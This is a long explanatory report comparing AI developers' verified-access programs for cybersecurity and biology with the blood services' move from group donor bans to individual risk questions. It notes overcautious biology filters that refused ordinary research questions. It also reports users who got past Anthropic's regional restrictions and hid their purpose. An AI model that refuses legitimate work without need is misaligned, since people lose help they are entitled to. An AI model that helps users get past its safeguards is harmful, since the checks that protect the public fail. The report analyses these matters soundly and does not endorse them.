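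With GPT-5.5, OpenAI used refusals to direct people to the program. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default model might flag the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and invite the user to get authorized, or it might decline and offer something defensive, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. At this stage, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels of access: the default model, the same model with "more precise safeguards" for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attacks, with stronger verification.

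In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red gave them models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how much difference this made, in which the company sent its models requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing logins and combining several exploits into one attack.

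OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with all safeguards on and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95 percent. Blue removed the external filters, but the general model still refused almost all requests because of its training. One request was for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies in the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, and the other models refused. A tester might need this tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but an intruder could also use it. For requests like this, protection at this stage depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits to Red.

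OpenAI has since made that decision stricter. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organizations. Now only organizations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, needs a separate approval even for organizations already in Red, and those using it through the API can connect only from internet addresses on an approved list. As a further protection, OpenAI trained the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set", according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This matters when an agent works unsupervised for hours.

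Verification now gives individuals less than these tier names suggest. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. In October, by contrast, Anthropic opened Mythos models to verified individuals for defensive work. OpenAI and Anthropic both still reserve exploit writing mainly for organizations.

### Keys, regions and refusals

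Individuals who want Daybreak Blue today must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a login credential nobody can copy to another device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. They must set this up before they can start identity verification, which includes a government ID and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

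OpenAI first announced the hardware requirement for 1 September and later gave existing members until 1 October. Members who don't comply return to the standard level of access. A member whose only key stops qualifying can lose her approval and would have to repeat the identity check to regain it. These rules go further than Anthropic's for individuals, probably because passwords and ordinary phone codes are easy to steal through a fake login page. A hardware key is strong evidence that the person logging in has the device that the approved person registered, but it doesn't show what that person intends to do.

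Daybreak is not available in every region. Where it is unavailable, OpenAI says it cannot approve an account under its current verification and eligibility requirements. This restriction excludes a whole category of applicants before anyone assesses their individual credentials, so they can't overcome it with better evidence.

When OpenAI does decide on an application, it considers identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion measures usefulness rather than danger, so a harmless hobbyist could do badly on it. It also fits poorly with the objective, automated criteria that OpenAI promised in April.

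An applicant who fails may get another attempt. If she remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision, grant her access or give her details about the checks behind it. OpenAI doesn't explain this rule, but secrecy makes it harder for an impostor to learn which part of a false identity failed, and barring overrides prevents callers from persuading staff to let them in. However, an honest applicant also can't find out from staff whether the problem was her document, her camera or her description of her work.

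OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It apologized but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### Three proposals for screening scientists

Approval for cybersecurity does not relax the filters on biology, and biologists have waited longer for their own program. In August 2026, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this made the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic has since reduced the filters' interventions on elementary biology and medical questions by 85 percent, but Fable 5.1 still sends research questions to Opus models.

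Restricting access can deprive scientists of useful capabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the task of designing proteins that bind to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories tested its designs for 12 targets and found that nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. But Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI, because models trained on it could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

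*Know Your Scientist*, a proposal for screening the users of biological AI models, adapts banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks to research. Its three tiers are successive layers of protection, whereas Anthropic's are levels of access. First, research institutions vouch for their scientists. The developer then screens the model's outputs, for example by comparing a new protein sequence with those of known toxins. Finally, the developer monitors each scientist's use of the model for behaviour that doesn't fit the research they declared.

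A university that vouches for a virologist's work on a flu vaccine knows things that an AI company could hardly find out, such as whether she has a laboratory and whether her colleagues have heard of the project. If she later turns dishonest, the endorsement no longer protects against misuse, but screening for resemblance to known hazards could still stop her from obtaining a toxin's sequence. Such screening is weaker against a harmful design unlike anything on record. In that case, monitoring might reveal that she has spent three weeks on a topic unrelated to flu, but it might also flag an honest scientist who has changed topics, as scientists often do.

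*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes that developers sort their models' outputs into content categories and require a suitable form of verification for each. A verified virologist could then get detailed answers about viruses but not help with software exploits, and a pupil asking about photosynthesis would need no verification. Software would need to identify only the subject of an answer, since the verification system would check who is asking.

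The tests by Saebo and colleagues give some support to that division of work, because a rule based only on the type of task outscored every model. But recognizing a subject can also be difficult. Anthropic's 85 percent reduction suggests that its earlier biology filters often mistook school or medical questions for dangerous ones. The companies already use a coarse version of the idea, with separate approvals for cybersecurity and biology. Finer categories would let more people avoid verification but also create more boundaries for classifiers to get wrong.

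The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit focused on nuclear and biological dangers, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools in January 2026. Under managed access, the developer decides who can use a tool and on what terms, instead of releasing it to everyone or keeping it private. The controls are stricter where the risk is greater. This is harder for a university laboratory that builds a specialized protein model than for Anthropic, because the laboratory has no department for checking customers. If the laboratory posts the model for anyone to download, it also can't monitor users or withdraw access later.

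### The companies' biology programs

OpenAI has several overlapping programs for biology. One of them, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted version of OpenAI's services to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's governance and safety arrangements, including biosafety, before admitting it.

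In April 2026 OpenAI added GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research, and limited it to selected business customers. These customers must work on improving human health, conduct legitimate research, and maintain strong security and governance. Trusted developers can also get free access for defensive projects. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company will sponsor their access, and its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists suitable projects, such as monitoring for outbreaks, modelling epidemics and developing medical countermeasures.

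Another program, which relaxes the limits on OpenAI's mainline models, comes closest to *Know Your Scientist*. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an institution applies on behalf of its users. The person who submits the form must have a verifiable identity and connection to the institution, and the authority to act for it. The research must also be consistent with the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval.

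Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would cover an investor checking a biotechnology company's claims. An institution may use the models only for the activities in its approved application. For example, a hospital that applied for diagnostic work would have to tell OpenAI before starting materially different work.

Most of the remaining terms concern people inside the institution. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats. The institution must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a successful claim, unless it is a government body legally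 barred from agreeing to this.

That last condition gives institutions a reason to vouch carefully. A bank that fails to check its customers can face a fine, and the contract here creates some of the same pressure. The condition could also lead a cautious university to refuse to vouch for anyone whose research sounds alarming, including people who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them. Scientists without an institution to vouch for them cannot apply at all.

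Anthropic developed its newer Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and announced in September 2026 that the first participants had enrolled. Members use Mythos 5.1 with some safeguards adjusted for professional research and the rest left in place. At the time, only a set of US organizations had access to the model, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more American and foreign partners. Anthropic had published far less about how it would assess biologists than about how it assesses penetration testers.

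### Which evidence answers which question

| Question | Evidence that programs use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person who they say they are? | Government ID, live selfie, business registration, company email address | Somebody else may use the account later |
| Are they qualified? | Certificates, accreditation, credits for finding flaws, a post at a research institution | Skill also makes a dishonest person more dangerous |
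| Is the purpose legitimate? | Description of the work, authorization for each test, client references, fit with the institution's mission | Much of it comes from the applicant |
| Does their conduct fit the purpose? | Retained conversations, flagged requests, location, reports from the institution | It arrives only after access has begun |

Companies are best equipped to verify identity. A document and a selfie can connect an account to a real person, and hardware keys and short-lived API keys help ensure that the same person keeps using it. Identity matters partly because it makes other evidence usable. Someone banned from an anonymous account can open another, but a company that has verified her identity can recognize her if she applies again.

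Anthropic asks for plenty of evidence of qualifications at the higher tiers but almost none at the lowest. It asks a freelance bug hunter for her passport and a description of her work, while it asks a small testing firm for certificates and a client reference. This makes sense if the lowest tier unlocks little that could do harm. It becomes harder to defend as the models in that tier improve, because the freelancer can get more help from Claude after passing the same check.

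Purpose is the hardest matter to establish in advance. The best evidence comes from someone with something to lose, such as a client who has authorized a test or a university that has signed a contract. Without such a person, the company has only the applicant's description, and a liar can write a good one. (How often people get through with false answers or borrowed identities is a question for a later section.)

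The description is still useful because reviewers can compare it with what the applicant does next. If a user has said she analyses malware for a hospital, a long session probing a foreign bank's login page looks suspicious. Without her statement, the same session could be ordinary penetration testing. This is why the monitoring in *Know Your Scientist* depends on scientists declaring their research at the start, and why OpenAI requires institutions to report material changes to what they wrote on the form.

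A user's conduct can justify cutting off their access even when their purpose is unknown. Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 after seeing activity that resembled bioweapons research, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide article that draws on a New York Times report. Anthropic does not know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. It acted because they had bypassed its geographic restrictions and taken steps to hide the purpose of their work.

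Hiding the purpose of the work is stronger evidence of harmful intent than disguising a location. Any scientist in a country that Anthropic excludes has to disguise her location to use Claude, whether she studies anthrax or wheat, so the disguise reveals little about her intentions. A researcher might also hide her purpose, but to get a legitimate question past an oversensitive filter. The more harmless people a company's rules shut out, the more of them will behave evasively, which makes dangerous users harder to identify by their conduct.

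## How did blood services move from excluding groups to assessing individuals?

In January 1983, American blood banks could not test donations for AIDS because nobody had yet identified the virus that causes it, so they could only decide whose blood to accept. Authorities in many countries later excluded men who have sex with men (MSM), and some version of that rule lasted for decades. Better tests eventually allowed blood services to ask about each donor's recent conduct instead, but officials needed years of evidence before they agreed on the questions.

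### Why blood services excluded gay men

The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) began reporting on the AIDS epidemic in June 1981, first describing 26 homosexual men who had unusual infections. By January 1983, its investigators had strong evidence that blood could carry the disease. People who belonged to no known risk group were developing AIDS after transfusions or treatment for haemophilia. The disease was also spreading in a similar pattern to hepatitis B, which spreads through blood.

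HIV infected more than half of the 16,000 haemophiliacs in the United States and over 12,000 transfusion recipients, according to the Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), a report commissioned by the US health department. Haemophiliacs were especially exposed because manufacturers made their clotting treatment from the pooled plasma of 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors, and one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch.

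In January 1983, CDC scientists suggested that blood banks turn away people in the groups known to be at risk of AIDS, as companies that collected plasma had begun to do the month before. They also suggested using an existing test for signs of hepatitis B as a stand-in for an AIDS test, which blood banks didn't have. Most blood banks rejected the hepatitis test, and only a few asked men about sex with other men. Their associations instead recommended asking donors about early symptoms and contact with AIDS patients. In March, the Public Health Service announced that people at high risk should not donate, but policy changed little for the rest of the year.

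The inquiry found that both the blood banks and the government "consistently chose the least aggressive option" among the precautions they could defend. Blood bank officials had estimated the risk at one in a million transfusions and kept to that figure throughout 1983, even as the evidence against it grew. The Institute of Medicine thought they had picked a number low enough to justify doing nothing more. The FDA now estimates that the risk before testing was about 1 in 2,500 units of blood, which is 400 times higher. The inquiry warned against judging them too harshly in hindsight, but concluded that blood banks could reasonably have started both precautions in January 1983 and that either would probably have reduced the number of infections.

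Blood services had good reasons for a group rule at that point. AIDS was most common among gay men, who in some regions gave blood often. Infected people could go for years without symptoms, so a medical examination revealed little about whether a donor was infected. Anthropic had a similar reason for blocking exploit writing for all users of Fable 5.

### The first test did not end the ban

Researchers showed in 1984 that HIV causes AIDS, and the FDA approved the first tests for donated blood in 1985. It then tightened the rule in September 1985, recommending that blood centres indefinitely refuse any man who had had sex with another man, even once, since 1977. According to the FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023), it did so because AIDS cases were strongly clustered among men who have sex with men and researchers had since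 found high rates of HIV in this group.

The first tests detected antibodies, which the immune system produces in response to the virus. A newly infected donor has not yet produced enough of them to be detected, so he can test negative during this window period and still infect a patient. The ban excluded many of the men most likely to be newly infected, along with far more who were not.

It also treated similar risks very differently. AABB, an association of blood banks and transfusion services, compares the successive US rules in *Implementation of Individual Donor Assessment*. Under the 1992 version, a woman who had slept with a man she knew to have HIV could give blood 12 months later, but a man whose only sexual contact with another man was in 1978 could never give blood, although an antibody test would easily have detected an infection that old.

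Nucleic acid tests, which American blood centres have used for HIV since 1999, detect the virus's own genetic material, so they can find an infection before the immune system responds. They shortened the window period for HIV to around ten days in the United States, according to *HIV Risk Behavior Profiles Among Men Who Have Sex with Men* (Custer, Whitaker and colleagues, 2023). American laboratories save money and time by testing donations in pools of 6 to 16, but pooling makes the test slightly less sensitive. *Perceived risk of HIV transmission by blood transfusion* (Gahan, Seed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the window in Australia is 8.5 days for pools of 16 and 5.4 days for donations tested one at a time.

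When the window period is short, a blood service only has to ask donors about recent events, because the laboratory will find almost any infection more than a few weeks old. The FAIR group's *Can donor selection policy move from a population-based donor selection policy* (2020) explains how the usual three-month waiting period is calculated for the UK. International experts recommend waiting at least twice the longest window period among the infections that most threaten the supply. In the UK, the longest is 30 days, for hepatitis B, compared with 9 for HIV. Doubling 30 days and adding another 30 as a precaution gives 90.

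Laboratory tests do miss a few older infections. People who have carried hepatitis B for many years sometimes have too little virus in their blood for the tests to detect. Neither questions about the past three months nor a ban on donations from men who had sex with men during that time can catch those cases.

### From a lifetime to three months

Australia was the first country to replace the indefinite exclusion nationally. From 2000 it accepted men who had not had oral or anal sex with another man for 12 months. The United States made the same change only in December 2015, 16 years after its blood centres started using nucleic acid tests, so the need for better tests can't have been the only reason for the delay.

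Much of the delay was spent gathering evidence. In 2010 the US government set up a working group of several agencies, which commissioned studies of infected donors' behaviour, how well people understood the donor questionnaire, and what MSM thought about the rule. Another study measured how often staff mistakenly released blood that should have stayed in quarantine. This matters because accepting more infected donors puts more infected blood into storage, even if the tests catch all of it. The results were available in 2014, alongside reassuring data from Australia and other countries. The FDA's advisers supported a 12-month rule but asked for more research on alternatives to waiting periods.

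The FDA also launched a national monitoring system in 2014, before it loosened the rule, to compare infections among donors before and after each change. Two years of data under the 12-month rule showed no increase in risk. By then the UK and Canada had moved to three months and reported no problems. In April 2020, when the pandemic was causing blood shortages, the FDA adopted three months too and told blood centres they could apply it immediately. At the same time, it replaced the indefinite exclusion of people who had injected drugs or exchanged sex for money, and the 12-month wait after a tattoo or piercing, with three-month waits.

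The three-month rule was much narrower than a lifetime ban, but it was still a category restriction. A man who had been faithful to his husband for 20 years could donate only if the couple gave up sex for three months, while a heterosexual man with four new partners in the same period could donate without waiting.

A rule like this can rest on a sound generalization and still exclude mostly harmless people, as figures from New Zealand show. *Eligibility to donate blood under an individual donor assessment policy* (Saxton, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that MSM there were about 350 times as likely as heterosexuals to receive an HIV diagnosis. Yet only 1.3 percent of MSM had undiagnosed HIV in 2011. The other 98.7 percent either didn't have HIV or knew they had it, and a question about HIV status could have excluded those who knew. The country rule in the invented example of AI applicants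 had much the same effect.

### Four countries, one sequence

| Country | Longer exclusion | 12 months | 3 months | Individual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Indefinite, from 1985 | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Permanent, until 2011 | 2011 | 2017 (Northern Ireland 2020) | 2021 |
| Canada | Indefinite at first | Until 2019 | 2019 | 2022 |
| New Zealand | 10 years from 1998, 5 years from 2008 | 2014 | 2020 | May 2026 |

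Each of these countries moved in steps and could look at results from its own donors, or from countries ahead of it, before taking the next one. Italy did not. It went directly from a permanent ban to individual assessment in 2001, and the FAIR group notes that Italy and Spain wrote their policies into law without a formal risk assessment. (HIV rates among Italian donors did not change significantly afterwards, though they were and remain high.)

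New Zealand expanded its testing before it changed its donor questions. In December 2025 it began checking every donation for two more viruses, hepatitis A and parvovirus B19. MSM are more likely than other people to catch hepatitis A, according to the New Zealand Blood Service's *Introduction of new testing regime marks another milestone towards Individualised Donor Assessments*, so testing for it offered some protection as more of them became eligible to donate. Since 4 May 2026 the service has asked all donors about new or multiple partners and anal sex. Many MSM became eligible under the new questions, but the service warned that some heterosexual donors would, for the first time, have to wait three months to donate.

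Other countries are still making the change. Australia introduced individual assessment on 20 April 2026, and male donors there no longer have to say whether they have had sex with a man, according to AABB's *Individual Donor Assessment Takes Effect in Australia* (2026). *Iceland implements gender-neutral blood donor rules* (Lavers, 2026) reports that Iceland, which still had a permanent exclusion in June 2020, introduced gender-neutral rules on 1 September 2026.

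### How the UK chose its questions

A blood service that stops asking men whether they have had sex with men needs other questions that predict recent infection. Donors also need to understand those questions, answer them reliably and keep donating. The UK blood services set up the FAIR (For the Assessment of Individualised Risk) group to find such questions. Its members included scientists, patients, donors and LGBT health charities.

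The group used evidence from epidemiologists, who reviewed published research on how people acquire infections and examined records of infected UK donors. Psychologists at the University of Nottingham also ran surveys and focus groups to find out which questions people would accept and answer consistently.

Donor records showed that the existing rule did not cover most donors with recent infections. In 2018 and 2019, UK blood services found 85 donors who had acquired an infection within the previous year. Seventy had syphilis and 15 had a virus such as HIV or hepatitis B. Only 14 were known to be MSM, and only four of those had broken the three-month rule. Many recently infected donors therefore had risks that a question about sex between men would not have revealed. These figures don't show that MSM were at low risk, because the rule was already keeping most sexually active MSM from donating.

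From the wider research, the group identified three factors linked to infection: new or multiple partners, a recent bacterial infection such as gonorrhoea, and drug use during sex ("chemsex"). People who reported one of these were more likely to report the others. Blood services could therefore start with one question about new or multiple partners to identify the donors who needed further questions, and everyone else could skip the most intrusive one, about anal sex.

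Condom use was harder to assess. It reduces the risk of infection, so a fully individual assessment would take it into account. But the psychologists found that people answered questions about it less reliably than questions about other behaviour, and donation sessions offered little privacy for detailed questions. Asking every donor with a new partner about condoms would also have excluded many people who could already give blood, so the group left the question out. A man who always uses a condom with a new partner now waits as long as a man who never does, which fits Schauer's observation that an individual inquiry still depends on deciding in advance which facts count.

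The group did not calculate how much its proposal would change the risk to patients, although earlier UK reviews had done so for HIV. It lacked data on how often the newly eligible men caught hepatitis B, the infection that most concerned it. It still recommended the change, along with close monitoring of infections and of donors who broke the rules. It described the new questions as a first step towards a fully individual policy.

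The UK introduced the questions in summer 2021, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *For The Assessment of Individualised Risk (FAIR)*. Staff now ask all donors whether they have ever had syphilis and whether, in the past three months, they have had gonorrhoea, used drugs during sex, or had a new partner or more than one. Anyone who answers yes about partners must then say whether they had anal sex. Canada adopted similar questions in 2022 but left out the one about drugs during sex.

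### The questions the FDA adopted in 2023

In May 2023 the FDA recommended that American blood centres drop their questions about sex between men, and about women's sex with such men, and put the same questions to everyone. Its guidance isn't legally binding. The main provisions on sex and HIV medication are these:

| What the donor reports | How long the donor must wait |
|---|---|
| A new sexual partner in the past 3 months, and anal sex in the past 3 months | 3 months from the most recent sexual contact |
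| More than one sexual partner in the past 3 months, and anal sex in the past 3 months | 3 months from the most recent sexual contact |
| Medication by mouth to prevent HIV | 3 months from the last dose |
| Medication by injection to prevent HIV | 2 years from the last injection |
| Ever having taken medication to treat HIV, or ever having tested positive | Permanent exclusion |

"Sex" here includes oral and vaginal sex, with or without a condom. A former partner counts as new if the two got back together within the past three months. The FDA singles out anal sex because it carries a much higher risk of HIV than other kinds of sex. A donor with one long-standing partner does not have to answer the question about anal sex, but a donor with two partners does. If the answer is yes, that donor has to wait to donate, even if the anal sex was only with a spouse of many years.

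The guidance keeps a three-month wait for several other risks, including injecting non-prescribed drugs, exchanging sex for money, and having sex with anyone who has ever tested positive for HIV. Donors must also wait three months after finishing treatment for syphilis or gonorrhoea.

The FDA makes people wait months after taking PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis) before they can donate blood, even though it protects them from HIV. In the rare cases where someone on PrEP becomes infected, the drugs can suppress the virus enough to delay detection, so the donation might pass every test and still infect a patient. The wait is two years for injected drugs because they stay in the body much longer than pills. The same rules cover post-exposure prophylaxis (PEP), which people take after a possible exposure to HIV.

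HIV treatment can lower the virus to a level that tests can't detect, and at that level a person does not pass it on through sex. But the drugs never remove the virus completely, and a transfusion puts a large volume of blood directly into a vein, so it could still transmit HIV. The FDA added a question about HIV treatment because some people had donated while being treated for an infection they knew they had. It also asks blood centres to tell donors not to stop taking prescribed medication in order to give blood.

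So even with individual assessment, blood services still needed restrictions based on what a test can detect. A man who takes PrEP every day may well be less likely to have HIV than one who doesn't, but the blood service is less able to confirm this with a test.

### What the ADVANCE study found

The FDA had funded the ADVANCE study (Assessing Donor Variability and New Concepts in Eligibility) to see whether questions of this kind could work among American MSM. *Participants Needed in Blood Donor Study*, a recruitment notice, described it as a first step towards learning whether a questionnaire about individual risk could be as effective as the three-month rule.

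Three large blood organizations ran the study between December 2020 and November 2022 in eight metropolitan areas: Atlanta, Los Angeles, Memphis, Miami, New Orleans and Baton Rouge (counted as one), Orlando, San Francisco, and Washington, DC. Custer and colleagues chose places where MSM were catching HIV at high rates. They recruited men interested in giving blood who had had oral or anal sex with a man in the past three months. They raised the upper age limit from 30 to 39 during the study to find more participants. They excluded men who had already received an HIV diagnosis, injected drugs, exchanged sex for money or recently had a sexually transmitted infection.

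At the first visit, 1,566 men answered questions about their partners, sexual behaviour and use of PrEP, and gave a blood sample. Laboratories tested the samples for tenofovir, a drug in PrEP pills, and for HIV, using both antibody and nucleic acid tests. About three weeks later, the men could return for their results. A longer questionnaire, completed by 1,197 men, included questions about new partners.

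Four men tested positive for HIV. Of the 1,562 without it, 789 (50.4 percent, by the study's count) had not taken PrEP in the past three months. The researchers applied the FDA's questions to these 789. About two thirds (66.2 percent) had had only one partner or no anal sex. Of the 510 for whom they also had answers about new partners, 69 percent had had no new partner or no anal sex with one.

To qualify as a donor, a man had to be off PrEP and pass both partner questions. Of the 1,278 men whose answers allowed a full assessment, 313 (24.5 percent) qualified. None would have qualified under the three-month rule, because every participant had recently had sex with a man.

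The PrEP question alone excluded about half of the men. Most of them would probably have failed the later questions anyway. Among the PrEP users who completed the second questionnaire, 82.5 percent reported more than one male partner in three months, compared with 35.5 percent of the men not taking it. Men with more partners have more reason to take PrEP, so this difference is what one would expect if participants were answering honestly.

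ADVANCE was a cross-sectional study, so it recorded each man's behaviour and infection status at roughly one point in time. Its data can show that a few simple questions separate MSM with many partners from those with one, and can be used to estimate how many might become eligible. But they can't show how many of the men who passed would later catch HIV, or how many infected donations the questions would let through. Custer and colleagues state that the study was too small to determine whether individual questions reduce HIV risk as well as the three-month rule does.

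The four HIV infections the study found were no help with that comparison either, because none was recent, and blood services worry most about people infected in the past few days or weeks. One of the four men already knew he had HIV. Without recent cases, the researchers could not check whether the men who failed the questions were the ones catching the virus, so they had to rely on earlier research linking new and multiple partners to infection.

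The participants were also unusually well educated compared with MSM in general, and they had a lower rate of HIV, perhaps because men who knew they had it also knew they couldn't donate. Custer and colleagues expect the findings about partners and types of sex to hold in other parts of the country, but not those about PrEP, because access to it varies so much by location. They did not study heterosexual donors, who would answer the new questions in far greater numbers than MSM.

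Accounts differ on how much the study influenced the FDA. America's Blood Centers' *ADVANCE Study Data Available* (2023) reports the FDA's explanation that the study played a pivotal role in the draft guidance of January 2023, while AABB's *ADVANCE Study Results Support Individual Donor Assessment* (2023) calls it one of several key factors. The final guidance draws heavily on experience abroad. By then, the UK had used individual questions for nearly two years and Canada for less than one, and neither had reported a safety problem. The FDA expected the same in the United States and planned to check using the monitoring system it had set up in 2014.

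## How much risk remained after blood services changed their rules?

After blood services adopted individual questions, they had to check that patients were no worse off. They estimate the residual risk from the infections they find in donors, because too few people catch HIV from a transfusion for counting them to be useful. Yawitch, Davison and Brailsford, writing for the UK's transfusion safety scheme, list 33 confirmed viral transmissions of all kinds since 1996, most of them hepatitis B or E, and none in 2025.

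### From infected donors to a risk per donation

*Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025), by the UK blood services' advisory committee, JPAC, defines residual risk narrowly as the risk that tests miss a potentially infectious donation made in the window period.

Suppose that 100,000 people give blood regularly and two of them catch HIV during a year. The *incidence*, or rate of new infections, is then 2 per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year). Suppose also that the tests need nine days to detect the virus. The two infected donors spend 18 days in the window period between them, while the whole group lives through 36.5 million days. A donation made on a random one of those days therefore has an 18 in 36.5 million chance of being infectious and undetectable. That is 0.49 per million, or about one donation in two million. In general:

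Residual risk per donation ≈ incidence × window period in days ÷ 365

Suppose a new rule admits a group whose members catch HIV at ten times the rate of existing donors, and they make up 1 percent of all donors. The average incidence rises from 2 to 2.18 per 100,000 person-years (99 percent of 2, plus 1 percent of 20). The residual risk rises 9 percent, to 0.54 per million. Each donation from the new group is ten times as risky as anyone else's, but the group gives so few donations that the total risk rises only slightly.

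If the group's rate were 100 times as high, the total would roughly double, to 0.98 per million. The result therefore depends heavily on which members of the group volunteer and pass the screening questions. Men with one long-standing partner may have a much lower rate than MSM in general.

The window period matters just as much. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study of donors in Benin, uses the same formula with a 22-day window for HIV, because the laboratories there lacked nucleic acid tests. With that window, the original 100,000 donors would carry a risk of 1.2 per million. Shortening the window to nine days lowers the risk by far more than admitting the group with ten times the rate raises it.

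### Where the numbers come from

Blood services calculate incidence mainly from repeat donors. If someone tested negative in March and positive in September, the infection must be new. The researchers in Benin divided the number of such cases by the total time between each donor's first and last donations.

AJMC's *Overall Incidence of HIV in Donated Blood Declined* (2025) describes how American researchers estimated incidence among first-time donors, who have no earlier test result to compare. They looked for donations in which the nucleic acid test found a virus but the antibody test did not, which is typical of very recent infection. They used the rate of these donations to adjust the repeat donors' incidence for first-time donors, then averaged the two groups, weighted by size. The study reported an HIV incidence of 1.2 per 100,000 person-years and a risk of 1 in 3.3 million donations,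 which is what the formula gives for a window of about nine days.

The formula assumes that people are no more likely to give blood during the window period than at any other time. That would be wrong if people worried about a recent encounter gave blood to get a free HIV test. Researchers call this test-seeking, and it would make the true risk higher than the estimate.

The formula also leaves out human error and test failures outside the window period, such as a test that misses an infection several months old.

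The formula also has no term for donors' honesty. Donors who hide a risk do affect the measured incidence if they later test positive, so an estimate based on last year's donors reflects any dishonesty among them. But someone predicting the effect of a new rule has to guess how many people will answer truthfully. In Australia, 21 percent of the infections found in donors in 2023 involved risk factors that the donor had not disclosed before giving blood, according to the Kirby Institute's *Transfusion-transmissible infections in Australia* (2024).

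Other omissions make the estimate overstate the harm to patients. Yawitch and colleagues point out that hospitals never use some of the blood and that some recipients are not susceptible to the infection. Others die of the illness that brought them to hospital before anyone notices the infection. These omissions, along with wide uncertainty in the estimates, may help explain why far fewer transmissions are observed in the UK than the formula predicts.

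### What the models predicted

A blood service cannot measure infections among donors it doesn't yet accept, so it has to model them before changing a rule. In *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies that did this for the United States, Canada, the UK, France and Israel. Most went beyond the window-period formula, with eleven including errors by the tests and seven including human error in the laboratory.

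The modellers had to assume how many MSM would donate, how many of them had HIV and how many would ignore the rules. Nine of the models used ranges for these figures instead of single values. They ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges to produce a spread of possible results.

In all the plausible scenarios, the HIV risk under the relaxed rules was between 0.05 and 1.10 infected units per million donations. Shortening the exclusion from 12 months to three or four added at most 0.003 infected units per million, while replacing a permanent ban with a 12-month exclusion added up to 0.12. The increase in donors was also small, between 0.04 and 2.10 percent, so these changes were unlikely to do much for blood shortages.

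One study in the review modelled a much more drastic change, in which American blood centres dropped all their questions about risk, including those on injecting drugs and selling sex, and relied on laboratory tests. The model predicted 49 additional HIV-positive units a year. Mosselmans and colleagues rate the certainty of that estimate as very low, but it suggests that the low figures in the other models depend partly on donor selection, even with modern tests.

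### A 300 percent increase of 0.04 per million

Among the plausible scenarios, the largest relative increase in HIV risk came from replacing Canada's three-month exclusion with individual assessment. The model predicted a rise of 300 percent, or 0.04 infected units per million donations, which implies an increase from about 0.013 to about 0.053 per million. A service that collected a million donations a year would release one infected unit every 19 years instead of every 75.

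Mosselmans and colleagues suggest that a blood bank, which has to be cautious, would find a 300 percent increase in risk intolerable, while society as a whole might accept an additional 0.04 per million.

A blood bank's main job is to keep the supply safe, so a change that quadruples a risk looks like a failure, whatever the original risk. The bank also answers for each infected unit and has reason to remember what happened when its predecessors trusted low estimates. In May 2024, a British public inquiry reported on the infections of the 1970s and 1980s. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Safe Supplies 2024* acknowledges that the inquiry criticised blood services for acting slowly, and noted that they had delayed decisions while waiting for more information or a better test.

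Someone deciding for society would compare the extra 0.04 per million donations with the other risks patients already face and with the burden on people excluded from donating. In the UK, for instance, the estimated risk from newly acquired hepatitis B is 1.09 per million donations, about 27 times the increase in the Canadian model. On this view, the percentage increase is large mainly because the starting risk was tiny.

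The absolute figure is the better guide to how many patients will catch HIV, but the percentage also matters because of infections that can't yet be detected. HIV adds so little risk because the tests for it are excellent. If a new sexually transmitted infection spread among the same donors before a test existed, a rule that admitted several times as many infected people could do serious harm. Mosselmans and colleagues mention the mpox outbreak of 2022 as an example of an emerging infection that affected MSM early, and they regard donor selection as the main barrier against infections that laboratories can't yet detect.

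### Reasons to doubt the models

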